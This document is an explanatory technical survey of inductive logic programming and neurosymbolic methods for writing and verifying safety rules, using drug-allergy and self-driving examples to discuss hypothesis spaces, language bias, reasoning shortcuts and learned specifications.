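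Variables make the number of possible rules much larger. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, consider a task with only eight predicates, such as odd, even and tail. Ignoring variables, there are 162 ways to choose one to four of them. When rules can have up to four atoms and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 rules. A hypothesis can be any set of these rules, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses.

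For learners like Metagol, which build rules from templates, Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, uses a simple upper limit. A template with j conditions has j + 1 places for a predicate, counting the head. With p predicates and m templates there are at most m·p^(j+1) rules, and therefore at most

N = (m·p^(j+1))ⁿ

programs of n rules. With four templates, two conditions per rule and two rules per program, 10 predicates allow 16 million programs and 100 predicates allow 16 trillion.

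The number of examples needed grows far more slowly. A standard result in learning theory is that

s ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that a program which fits them all is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases of the same kind. For 95% confidence and an error of at most 10%, the task with 10 predicates needs 196 examples and the task with 100 needs 334. The extra predicates therefore mainly cost computing time. But 138 more examples may be hard to find if each one is a patient with a rare reaction.

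### Experiments on irrelevant knowledge

Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003), in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information*, tested whether experts can reduce the learner's running time by ranking predicates. Using biochemical data, they gave an ILP system sets of predicates in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. The system found a model about as accurate as the one it learned from all the predicates, in substantially less time. Adding the sets in random order worked less well.

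They recommend leaving out less relevant information to get a good first result quickly. That advice is risky where safety matters. If an allergy affects one patient in 10,000, ignoring it barely changes a rule's accuracy, so an expert who ranks predicates by how much they help prediction might put the allergy predicate last.

Cropper studied learners that add each program they learn to their own background knowledge. He compared one that kept every program for reuse with others that could forget some. In one experiment, a robot in a 6-by-6 grid had to move itself and a ball from one arrangement to another. In the other, the learner had to build Lego structures on a board six spaces long. He gave the learners up to 20,000 tasks, each with one example.

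| Learner | Robot tasks solved, out of 20,000 | Lego tasks solved, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | over 99% | about 80% |
| Forgets duplicate programs | 100% | 100% |

The robot result surprised Cropper, who had expected the learner that kept everything to be overwhelmed. It rarely needed to write more than two new rules because it could almost always reuse an old program. Forgetting duplicates still halved the learning time in the robot experiment, and cut it to a third in the Lego experiment. Cropper measured whether the learners found a program for each task, but not how accurate the programs were on new cases.

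He also tried a method that forgets a predicate when the expected cost of keeping it exceeds the expected cost of doing without it. The method estimates a predicate's relevance from the share of rules that use it. It rarely forgot anything and performed about as well as keeping every predicate. If a future version forgot more, designers would have to exempt predicates such as allergic, because a predicate for a rare exception appears in few rules.

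### What a safety requirement adds to the search

The allergy constraint can only remove hypotheses, but the predicates in a safety requirement can add many. Suppose each of a hospital's rules has four conditions chosen from 10 predicates. To state its safety requirements, the hospital adds the predicates allergic, pregnant, refuses, dosed_today and kidney_failure. If rules can use all 15, the number of possible sets of four conditions rises from 210 to 1,365.

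The designers can avoid most of this increase by defining a helper predicate, excluded(X), that is true if any of the five conditions holds. If rules can use the helper but not the five conditions, there are 11 predicates and 330 sets. The learner then cannot treat pregnancy differently from kidney failure, because the designers have already grouped them. The designers could instead keep the five predicates out of the rules and use them only to check for contradictions. The search would stay at 210 sets, but the learner might be unable to write a rule that respects the constraints.

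Other constraints can greatly reduce learning time. Cropper and colleagues' program Shrinker examines the background knowledge before learning starts. If no number on record is both odd and even, it excludes every rule that requires a number to be both. If every odd number on record is an integer, it excludes rules that require a number to be odd and an integer, because the integer condition is redundant. In one case, ten seconds of this preprocessing cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

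Shrinker provably never removes an optimal hypothesis, but "optimal" here means optimal on the training data. Suppose the record contains no allergic patients, and the background knowledge defines tolerates(X) as "not allergic(X)". Every ill patient in the record then tolerates the drug, so the condition looks redundant, and Shrinker excludes the safe rule give(X) ← ill(X), tolerates(X). This makes no immediate difference, because a learner that prefers short rules would choose give(X) ← ill(X) anyway. But if the designers reuse the same exclusions after an allergic patient is added, the learner can no longer find the safe rule. The designers therefore need to repeat the preprocessing whenever the record changes.

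### Language bias as a second place to write the answer

The user also has to specify the language bias, which restricts the rules the learner may consider. A common way to do this is with mode declarations:

```
modeh(1, give(+patient))
modeb(1, ill(+patient))
modeb(1, tolerates(+patient))
modeb(2, parent(+patient, -person))
```

The first line allows `give` in the head of a rule, and the others allow predicates in the body. The number limits how often a rule can use the predicate. Two is enough for `parent` if the record lists at most two parents per patient. A plus sign means that the variable must already appear in the rule, and a minus sign allows a new one.

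If someone declares tolerates(+drug) instead of tolerates(+patient), the learner cannot apply the condition to a patient, so it cannot learn the safe rule. Cropper and Dumančić warn that even a small mistake, such as a wrong type, makes a good solution unlikely. They add that users often adjust the declarations by trial and error and often need a PhD in ILP to use the tools.

Other systems use templates called metarules. For example, the template P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B) lets a learner define "grandparent" by using "parent" for both Q and R. A user who doesn't know the form of the solution has little basis for choosing templates. Without a recursive template, a learner cannot find the program for last letters even if its background knowledge includes tail.

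A well-chosen template can almost contain the answer. Suppose the only template is

P(A) ← Q(A), not R(A)

where P is give, and Q and R can each be ill or allergic. There are four possible rules, and only give(X) ← ill(X), not allergic(X) gives the drug to Ann and Bob. The learner returns the safe rule even without a constraint or a label for Bea, but whoever chose the template did most of the work.

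If the only template is P(A) ← Q(A), the search excludes the safe rule. With the allergy constraint and Bea in the record, the learner reports that it found no rule. Without an allergic patient on record, it returns give(X) ← ill(X), and its output doesn't show that a safer rule was excluded. Designers should therefore review the language bias as carefully as the constraints, even though it contains no statement about safety.

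### Cyc

The largest attempt to write knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat thought that AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, so his staff wrote down everyday facts, such as "people have to be awake to eat", in a language that extends first-order logic.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and the work was continuing. It contained about 25 million statements by then, but many of these concern particular things, so their number is not directly comparable with the estimated number of rules.

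The collection's size also caused logical problems. Cyc's developers divided it into contexts called microtheories, each of which is supposed to be consistent by itself but can contradict the others. General theorem proving was too slow, so Cyc came to rely on more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs.

Cyc did find users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to answer researchers' questions about heart surgery patients. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models could learn from Cyc because it can show the steps behind each conclusion. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure that needed endless additions and could not learn for itself. The dispute is hard to settle because, as Marcus and Ernest Davis complained in 2015, nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

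Project Halo provides better evidence on cost. In this test in the early 2000s, Lenat's company Cycorp and two other teams each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that their programs could answer exam questions. The organisers put the cost at roughly $10,000 per page.

At that price, a hospital could afford to encode a few pages of rules for a drug cabinet, and those rules could leave out common-sense facts such as that people are awake when they eat. But a household robot would need much of what Lenat's staff tried to write down, such as that sleeping people don't move out of the way, to predict whether an action will hurt someone. Cyc's history is a reason to doubt that anyone could finish such a specification by hand, even if every statement were easy to write.

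### Language models as writers of logic

Language models can now draft predicates in seconds. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had seven models invent predicates for an ILP system that had to learn nine poker hands, such as a pair or a straight. They disguised the hands as trains so that the models could not recall the rules of poker. Each model saw five positive and two negative examples per concept and had up to three attempts to improve its predicates. A trial counted as a success only if the system then learned the correct rule.

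| Source of the predicates | Check on the predicates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Base predicates only | none | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Language model | none | 58% |
| Language model | the model's own criticism | 73% |
| Language model | Prolog, run on examples | 80% |

The ILP system alone did better when the cards had fixed positions, learning six of the nine concepts. In the harder version, it could not require that two cards be different, which a rule for a pair needs. The models added this condition themselves. They also gave their predicates readable names, such as has_duplicate_rank, which help people check them.

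Prolog rejected definitions that did not run or used undefined predicates, then applied the rest to labelled examples and returned the results to the model. In one trial, a model defined a pair as two cards of the same suit. Prolog found such cards in the negative examples too, and the model switched to comparing ranks. Self-criticism by the model was less reliable than these checks, and lowered one model's success rate from 62% to 49%.

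The system also saved useful predicates for later tasks, and without them the average success rate fell from 80% to 67%. But for a flush, which needs only one shared suit, the success rate was 100% without the saved predicates and 91% with them. Irrelevant knowledge can apparently worsen a language model's results as well as enlarge a symbolic search.

A check against examples can miss a gap in a definition if no example covers the missing case. A model defined a straight as five different ranks in which the highest is four above the lowest. This leaves out ten, jack, queen, king and ace, because the data count an ace as one. The ILP system was able to add a rule for this hand because the examples included it. If a model left out a rare drug reaction in the same way, and no patient on record had suffered it, neither Prolog nor the learner would detect the omission.

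In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) automated more of the work. One language model reads sample descriptions and writes the predicates, types and mode declarations. Another looks for missing or redundant concepts, and ordinary code checks the syntax. After at most five rounds, a model translates the descriptions into facts, and an ILP system learns rules from them.

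They tested this on descriptions of shoes that were or were not suitable for business, and on scenes of coloured pieces that did or did not follow a hidden rule. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the new method's accuracy over the two tasks averaged 82% to 85%, depending on the language model. A competing method, in which the language model writes the hypothesis itself as code, reached 95% to 98% on the shoes but only 47% to 60% on the scenes, where relations between pieces matter and the new method reached 77% to 81%.

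These results are encouraging for reducing the labour of drafting, and newer models would probably do better. But Yang and colleagues generated their descriptions from logical facts using fixed sentence patterns, so each description had a clean translation back into logic, which hospital notes do not. Their system also retries failed translations, but this does not catch a translation that is valid Prolog and records the wrong fact. For example, a model might translate "mother allergic to penicillin" as an allergy of the patient's. Most ILP systems would then treat that fact as certain, because they tolerate errors in examples but not in background knowledge.

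### Who checks the meaning

A safety requirement often starts as a sentence in plain language, with no labelled examples to test a translation against. Suppose a hospital gives a language model this instruction: "Do not give the drug to patients who are allergic or pregnant without a doctor's approval." The model might write

```
← give(X), allergic(X), not approved(X)
← give(X), pregnant(X), not approved(X)
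```

or it might write

```
← give(X), allergic(X)
← give(X), pregnant(X), not approved(X)
```

The first version allows a doctor to approve a dose for an allergic patient, while the second allows nobody to do so. Both versions run, and each matches a possible reading of the sentence. A second model asked to criticise the translation might well repeat the first model's reading.

People can catch some of these errors by checking a translation piece by piece. The tool nl2spec uses language models to turn requirements into temporal logic. When its developers tested it on 36 difficult sentences in 2023, it translated fewer than half correctly at first, but more than four-fifths once users could correct the translations of individual phrases. Those users had to know what each sentence meant and understand enough logic to recognise a mistake.

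A pharmacist may know only the first of these. The designers could instead ask the model for several translations and search for a case where they give different results, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for competing specifications. Here, a solver would find the case of an allergic patient whose doctor has approved the dose, and the pharmacist can say, without reading a formula, whether that patient should get the drug. But if every translation contains the same mistake, the solver won't find a case for her to judge.

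## Hand-written constraints over learned predicates

A pharmacist can judge whether a rule about allergies means what she intended. She could not judge a definition of "pedestrian" written in terms of pixels, and the history of face detection suggests that nobody could write a good one. The usual remedy is to write only the rule by hand and let a neural network learn the predicates in it. For a self-driving car, the rule might be:

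```
stop ← pedestrian
stop ← red_light
```

Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic. In the medication task, nurses entered the allergy facts, whereas here a network produces the facts from a camera image. The rule is still easy to read, but it protects people only if the network sets `pedestrian` to true when somebody is in the road.

### From an image to a training signal

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the method with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. Each image has a label for the correct action, stop or go, but usually no labels for what is in the picture, because those cost more to collect. Training on one image has four steps:

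1. A network assigns a probability to each predicate, for example 0.9 to `red_light` and 0.2 to `pedestrian`.
2. A logic layer calculates the probability of each combination. If the two predicates are independent, the probability that neither is true is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
3. The layer adds up the combinations that lead to each action. The car may go only if neither predicate is true, so "go" has probability 0.08 and "stop" has 0.92.
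4. The training program compares this with the label. If the label is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If it is "go", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this kind, combines a neural network with a probabilistic version of Prolog. Because k yes-or-no predicates have 2^k possible combinations of values, DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a more compact form.

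The label "stop" contains no information about why the car should stop. If r is the probability of a red light and q that of a pedestrian, the probability of stopping is

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

A small increase in r raises P(stop) by 1 − q = 0.8 times that increase, while the same increase in q raises it by only 1 − r = 0.1 times that increase. If the image actually shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, training will still mainly raise r, the probability of a red light, because r was already high.

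The rule also gives less protection when its predicates are uncertain. If the network assigns 0.4 to `pedestrian` and 0 to `red_light`, "go" has probability 0.6. A system that always chooses the more likely action would drive on, despite a 40% chance that somebody is in the way. The designers could let the car move only when P(stop) is below 1%, which would prevent a few serious accidents at the expense of many unnecessary stops.

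### Stopping for the wrong reason

A reasoning shortcut is a way of satisfying the rule and getting the right answers with predicates that refer to the wrong things. For example, if training produces a network that makes `red_light` true whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never makes `pedestrian` true, the car still stops exactly when it should.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagined reusing such a network in an autonomous ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The designers therefore remove the red-light rule for emergencies, keep `stop ← pedestrian`, and leave the network unchanged.

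| In the road | Predicate that is true | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct action for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neither | goes | goes | go |
| Red light | `red_light` | stops | goes | go |
| Pedestrian | `red_light` | stops | **goes** | **stop** |
| Both | `red_light` | stops | **goes** | **stop** |

The car acts correctly in all four cases, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian in both cases that include one. The logic works correctly in both vehicles. If the network had swapped the two predicates instead, the ambulance would drive at a lone pedestrian and stop at a red light with nobody in the road.

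Testing the car's driving cannot reveal the problem, even on correctly labelled images that cover every combination, but checking its explanations might. If the car stops for a pedestrian and gives a red light as the reason, a person looking at the image will notice the mistake. However, someone has to check enough images, which amounts to labelling the predicates.

If we swap `pedestrian` and `red_light` in the car's rule, we get the same two clauses in a different order. Nothing in the rule connects one name with people and the other with traffic lights.

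The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a related distinction in 1990 between discriminating and identifying. A system discriminates between horses and cats if it gives them different symbols, but it identifies them only if it gives horses the symbol for "horse". The shortcut car discriminates between a clear road and a blocked one, which is enough for its task, but it does not identify what is blocking the road.

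### When a rule permits shortcuts

We can count the shortcuts. A network could map each of the four possible road situations to any of the four combinations of predicates, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The car must go when the road is clear, so the network has to map that situation to the correct combination. It can map each of the other three situations to any of the three combinations that make the car stop, so 3³ = 27 mappings always produce the right action. One of these is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

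The number of shortcuts grows quickly with more predicates. If the task also includes green lights, the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The car stops for the other seven of the eight combinations, so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. A rule that produced a different label for every combination would have no shortcuts.

According to Marconato and colleagues, four factors determine which shortcuts are possible: the rule, the training examples, the training objective and the network's design. More examples help if the existing ones leave out informative combinations. In a standard test, a network has to predict the sum of two handwritten digits from their pictures. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly,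 and therefore 4 as well. Also adding 5 + 3 = 8 does the same for 3 and 2. For the car, extra images do not help, because the 26 shortcuts fit every possible situation.

The network's design can rule out some confusions. For example, if a network received only the part of the image that contains the traffic lights, its output could not depend on pedestrians elsewhere. But another tool would have to find that part first, and such tools also make mistakes.

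Training does not steer a network away from shortcuts, but this does not prove that the network will learn one. Marconato and colleagues report many cases in benchmarks but say it is difficult to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate, rule-abiding predictions on the original task. Shortcuts matter when designers reuse the predicates, change the rule or rely on the explanations.

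### Remedies tested so far

The most direct remedy is to label the predicates in some of the training images. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) calls this the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts, but says such labels are rarely available. In the worst case, people would have to label an example of each of the 2^k combinations, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

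Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need far fewer labels. Their network turns each input into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept becomes that concept's prototype, and a new input probably belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. Suppose the only candidates for a digit are 3 and 8, and its squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 3 and 4 from the prototype for 8. The probability that it is a 3 is then

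e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.95

When the program adjusts the network to satisfy the rule, the size of the adjustment also depends on how close the input is to each prototype. A correction therefore tends to move an input towards a concept it already resembles.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that, with one labelled example per concept, the method raised the average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of DeepProbLog's predicates from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a logic puzzle with geometric shapes. They also report improvements on BDD-OIA. However, the method assumes that examples of a concept form a cluster. Pictures of the digit 3 look alike, but pictures of pedestrians may not, since one could show a child half hidden behind a parked van and another a crowd at a crossing.

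Marconato and colleagues compare the published evidence on whether each remedy prevents all shortcuts:

| Remedy | Arithmetic with digits | Scenes of simple shapes | Driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the predicates | yes | yes | no |
| Compare inputs with prototypes | yes | yes | no |
| Infer likely predicates from the correct action and train on them | yes | untested | no |
| Encourage the network to use all combinations of predicates | untested | untested | no |
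| Train on a second task | yes | untested | untested |
| Add rules | untested | untested | untested |

A "no" means some shortcuts remained, though the remedy may have reduced them. Researchers had tried four of these remedies on the driving images, and none was sufficient.

The untested remedies are promising for the car. If people label each image twice, once for an ordinary car and once for an ambulance in an emergency, a red light alone is labelled "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance, while a pedestrian is labelled "stop" for both, with or without a red light. The only remaining ambiguity is between a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light. The network can represent each in two ways, which gives four possibilities. One is correct, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to three, and none of the three would make either vehicle do the wrong thing. They might still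 cause errors in a later task, so the designers would have to choose the second task with future uses in mind.

They could also add a rule that a light is never both red and green. If the network already recognises green lights, this rule prevents it from using `red_light` to represent a pedestrian at a green light. It could still use `pedestrian` to represent red lights, but that would only make the ambulance stop too often.

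If shortcuts remain, designers can at least find out which predicates they affect. A method called bears trains a small group of networks, usually five to ten, to predict the right actions while differing in their predicates. One network might make `red_light` true for pedestrians, while another makes `pedestrian` true for red lights. Their averaged predictions are uncertain for both predicates but not for `green_light`, on which the networks agree. People can then focus on labelling pedestrians and red lights.

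Some checks for shortcuts can be run before training. The program countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task permits, and a 2026 procedure uses answer set programming to check whether a set of constraints permits any.

### Hand-written requirements for driving detectors

Labelling every predicate does not guarantee sensible predictions either. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, started from 22 videos of road traffic, each about eight minutes long. In these videos, people had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels for what it contained, what that thing was doing and where it was. The researchers then wrote 243 requirements in propositional logic, of which 214 state that two labels exclude each other. For example:

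← red_traffic_light, green_traffic_light

Another requirement is that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same dataset, gives the example that a traffic light cannot turn left. Together, the requirements reduce about 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels to about five million. Writing them took negligible effort compared with labelling the videos, so writing logic is not always the main obstacle.

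Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors that were among the best at the time. More than 90% of the predictions violated at least one requirement at every confidence threshold they chose for accepting a label, from 0.1 to 0.9. The detectors probably contradicted themselves less often than this, because many of the violations may be missing labels. Two of the requirements are that every box must contain a road user or traffic light, and that everything except a traffic light must have a location. A prediction without any labels violates exactly these two, and most predictions violated about two requirements. Still, all six detectors sometimes predicted that a traffic light was red and green at once.

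The researchers tried two ways to enforce the requirements. Adding a penalty to the training loss never significantly reduced the number of predictions with violations. Correcting the predictions afterwards removed every violation, because a solver changed labels until all 243 requirements held. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell slightly. When it gave priority to changing labels on which the detector was less reliable, accuracy stayed the same or rose. Combining the penalty and the correction raised one detector's accuracy score from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100.

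A corrected prediction can still be wrong. If a detector labels a light both red and green, deleting either label satisfies the requirement. If the light is really red and the solver deletes "red", the car receives a consistent description of the road and may drive into the junction.

The ROAD-R requirements also describe traffic rather than prescribe behaviour. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people sometimes cross elsewhere. They even dropped the requirement that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some human labels contradicted it. Requirements used to correct a description of the road must always be true. A prohibition such as "do not go if there is a pedestrian" must instead constrain the car's action. If a solver could satisfy it by changing the description, it might delete the pedestrian, just as the allergy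 constraint led to the false conclusion that Bea had no allergy.

According to Marconato and colleagues, researchers had not yet used ROAD-R to study reasoning shortcuts as of July 2026. Newer methods build the correction into the network, so every output meets the requirements.

### Invented predicates and general vision models

In the examples so far, people chose the predicates and a network learned to recognise them. Some ILP systems for images also invent predicates. NeSy-π (Sha et al., 2023) uses neural networks to detect the objects in a scene, then groups relations between them into new predicates for an ILP system. But an invented predicate has no intended meaning to check it against. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ILP system that invents a predicate for mammals while learning to classify animals. A person might read its definition and name it `mammalian`, although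 it covers a slightly different group.

If a system learns both its rules and its predicates, errors in one can hide errors in the other. Suppose it has to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and each training example has two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The system could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on every example, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a possible answer. Labelling the digits would correct the readings but might not teach the system the right rule.

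Predicates can also come from general vision models trained on images and text. Gertjan Burghouts and colleagues (2024) wrote first-order queries for situations such as an abandoned tool on a floor and used these models to find the objects in each query. The models do not learn what a tool is from the query, so they cannot learn a shortcut from an ambiguous one. Burghouts and colleagues attributed most of the errors to biases in the models.

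Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that models trained on huge numbers of captioned images learn useful predicates, since captions distinguish objects that a driving rule does not. But they urge caution because studies from 2025 found that these models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models probably fail less often. A designer who relies on such a model to recognise pedestrians would still have to measure how often it misses them in images from the car's cameras.

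### What remains of the guarantee

A guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians now depends on two claims:

1. If the predicate `pedestrian` is true, the car stops.
2. If there is a pedestrian in the road, the predicate `pedestrian` is true.

A logic layer can guarantee claim 1, but only tests on images can support claim 2. If the network recognises 99.9% of pedestrians, the car will miss about 10 in 10,000 on average, even with a perfect proof of claim 1. The hospital had the same problem with unrecorded allergies. But a missing entry in a patient's file is usually an isolated mistake, whereas a reasoning shortcut can affect every pedestrian.

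Later work gives reason to qualify Leech and colleagues' 2020 judgement that hybrids tend to lose ILP's safety properties, at least where the property is compliance with a written specification. DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any action that would violate the rule under the predicates it has assigned, and the corrected detectors in ROAD-R always satisfy their requirements. Systems that only add a penalty during training lack this guarantee, because a network that satisfies the rule on the training images may violate it on new ones.

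Their judgement is better supported for the other properties. ILP's rules are easy to verify, but a proof about the ambulance could be worthless, because the ambulance satisfies "always stop if `pedestrian` is true" only because its network never makes `pedestrian` true. The rules are also easy to edit, but removing one clause made a network that had been safe in the car dangerous in the ambulance. The explanations are readable, but they mention red lights that do not exist.

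Designers can recover some of these properties by labelling the predicates that matter most. Confusing a red light with a stop sign is usually less serious than confusing it with a pedestrian, so Marconato and colleagues recommend supervising the high-stakes distinctions directly. With a modest set of images labelled for pedestrians and red lights, the ambulance's designers could have discovered the problem before they changed the rule.

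## Learning the specification from examples

A pharmacist who cannot define a harmful dose can usually tell whether a particular dose was a mistake. Leech and colleagues therefore suggest using ILP to write specifications. People choose the predicates and supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, ILP proposes rules that fit the examples, and people check and edit the rules. They then pass the edited rules to another learning system that accepts logical expressions, such as a graph neural network, which processes objects and the links between them. In the driving systems, by contrast, people wrote the rule and a network learned the predicates.

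Leech and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the other system receives exactly the formula that people approved. Designers can enforce this formula as they would a hand-written rule, for example with a run-time check. Most of the open questions come earlier, and are about where the rule comes from and whether people can tell that it is right.

### Learning from people's verdicts

In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) worked through these earlier steps on a small set of file-sharing rules. Members have to share a piece of a file before they download another, but VIP members are exempt. The draft rules lacked the exemption and contained a mistyped variable. The designer described a sequence of downloads and listed some results the rules should produce. The draft didn't produce them, so an ILP system searched for the smallest change that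 would make the rules do so.

Without the time of each event, the mistyped rule went through these versions:

```
Draft:           downloaded(X, B) ← download(Y, Y, B), has(Y, B)
First proposal:  downloaded(X, B) ← has(Y, B)
Final rule:      downloaded(X, B) ← download(X, Y, B), has(Y, B)
```

Here download(X, Y, B) means that X downloads piece B from Y. Under the first proposal, everybody counts as having downloaded every piece that anybody has. The proposal still produced all the listed results, because the designer had ruled out only a few specific violations. The designer saw the mistake after asking for all the violations that followed from the new rules and finding unwanted ones at every step. After the designer added that no other violations may occur, the system found the intended rule. Corapi and colleagues state that the process is certain to reach the intended rules only with a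 complete set of cases, which they call an ideal.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) used ILP in *GenEth* to learn ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts. Each case compares two actions and scores them on features such as harm. Suppose a driver keeps drifting out of lane on an empty road. Taking control of the car scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The differences are 2 and −2, and the ethicists prefer that the car take control. When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicists have to add a feature or use a wider scale.

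GenEth learned a principle from six driving cases, with five alternative conditions, any of which makes one action preferable to another. Anderson and Anderson then put 28 dilemmas from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers. However, 60% of the questions came from cases the system had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. On every dilemma, a majority of the five agreed with the system, so there was at least considerable agreement to learn from.

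### Learning from accidents, court cases and trained agents

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, learned which situations on airport runways are dangerous. They took dangerous cases from accident and incident reports and safe ones from records of routine traffic. A language model translated the reports into logical facts, and a model that also processes images did the same for annotated pictures of airports. Experts had fixed a list of 13 predicates beforehand. The ILP system Popper then learned 15 rules, including this one:

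collision(A, B) ← cross_runway(A, R), landing_runway(B, R)

It classifies a situation as dangerous if one aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing.

Because the translations contained errors, Wang and colleagues added the reports one at a time. They kept a report, or sometimes only part of it, only if Popper could find rules that fitted both it and everything accepted so far. They tested the rules on 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples whose facts people had entered by hand. The rules identified 16 of the 44 dangerous examples when learned from ten reports, and 39 when learned from 300, with no false alarms at 300.

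These rules reached an F1 score of 94%. Running Popper once on all the extracted data reached 51%, and rules written directly by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 70%. Newer language models might come closer to 94%. To check that the predicates could express the test cases, the researchers also wrote a set of rules by hand with the same predicates, and it classified every test example correctly. This was not a fair comparison with the learned rules, but it does show that the predicates did not cause the five missed dangers. Runway procedures are already explicit enough that writing the rules by hand is a serious alternative to learning them.

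Court cases are another source of examples. In *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Treloar, Varghese and colleagues applied the ILP system PyGol to the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side normally gives way. The *Thomaseverett* had the *Esso Chittagong* on its port side, so it held its course. But the *Esso Chittagong* had priority because it was in a narrow channel and limited by its draught. The ships collided, and the courts found that the *Thomaseverett* had broken the rules. The researchers gave PyGol two invented encounters with a ship limited by its draught and one with an unrestricted ship, and it learned an exception that lets the ship with priority hold its course.

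In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) learned rules from the behaviour of a simulated car rather than from human verdicts. The car had been trained by reinforcement learning to put pedestrians' safety before both its passengers' safety and reaching its destination. From about 36,000 runs, the researchers produced 4,000 examples and learned three rules that fitted about 70% of the examples. None of the rules mentions obstacles. When the rules controlled the car, it hit obstacles 0.33 times per run on average, whereas the original agent never hit any. Some of these collisions may have happened because the researchers made the car drive slowly by default when no rule applied. It hit pedestrians about as often as the original agent did.

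Such rules help people inspect a trained agent, but they describe what it does, including its mistakes. They become a specification only if somebody decides the agent should behave that way.

### Two rules that fit the same cases

Doctors can desensitise some allergic patients by giving them tiny, slowly increasing doses. The tolerance usually lasts only as long as the patient keeps taking the drug. Suppose a hospital's record shows who has ever had this procedure, desensitised(X), and who has taken the drug regularly since, on_course(X). A pharmacist judges three proposed doses:

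| Patient | Allergic | Desensitised | Still on the course | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | no | no | no | safe |
| Bea | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| Eva | yes | yes | yes | safe |

Two rules fit all three verdicts:

```
unsafe(X) ← allergic(X), not desensitised(X)
unsafe(X) ← allergic(X), not on_course(X)
```

The two rules are equally long, so a preference for short rules does not decide between them. They give different results for Gus, an allergic patient who was desensitised last year and then stopped taking the drug. The rule about desensitisation allows him a dose that could kill him, and the rule about the course blocks it.

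An allergist would probably think of Gus. A busy pharmacist who saw only the rule about desensitisation might approve it, because it states a real medical exception and doesn't mention time. If she saw both rules, a solver could construct Gus as a case where they differ, and she could judge it. But if the record had no predicate for staying on the course, the learner could not propose the safer rule. The solver would then have no second rule to compare with the first, and somebody would have to think of Gus without its help.

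Three yes-or-no predicates distinguish up to eight kinds of patient. Verdicts on three kinds leave five open, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to complete the classification. With ten predicates there are up to 1,024 kinds, and verdicts on 100 of them leave 2⁹²⁴ ways. The language bias and a preference for short rules exclude most of these, but not necessarily the harmful ones. In a very small domain, people can check every case. MedEthEx, an earlier system by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, dealt with a medical dilemma that has only 18 possible combinations of three duties. From four training cases it learned a principle that covered the other 14, which an ethicist could review one by one.

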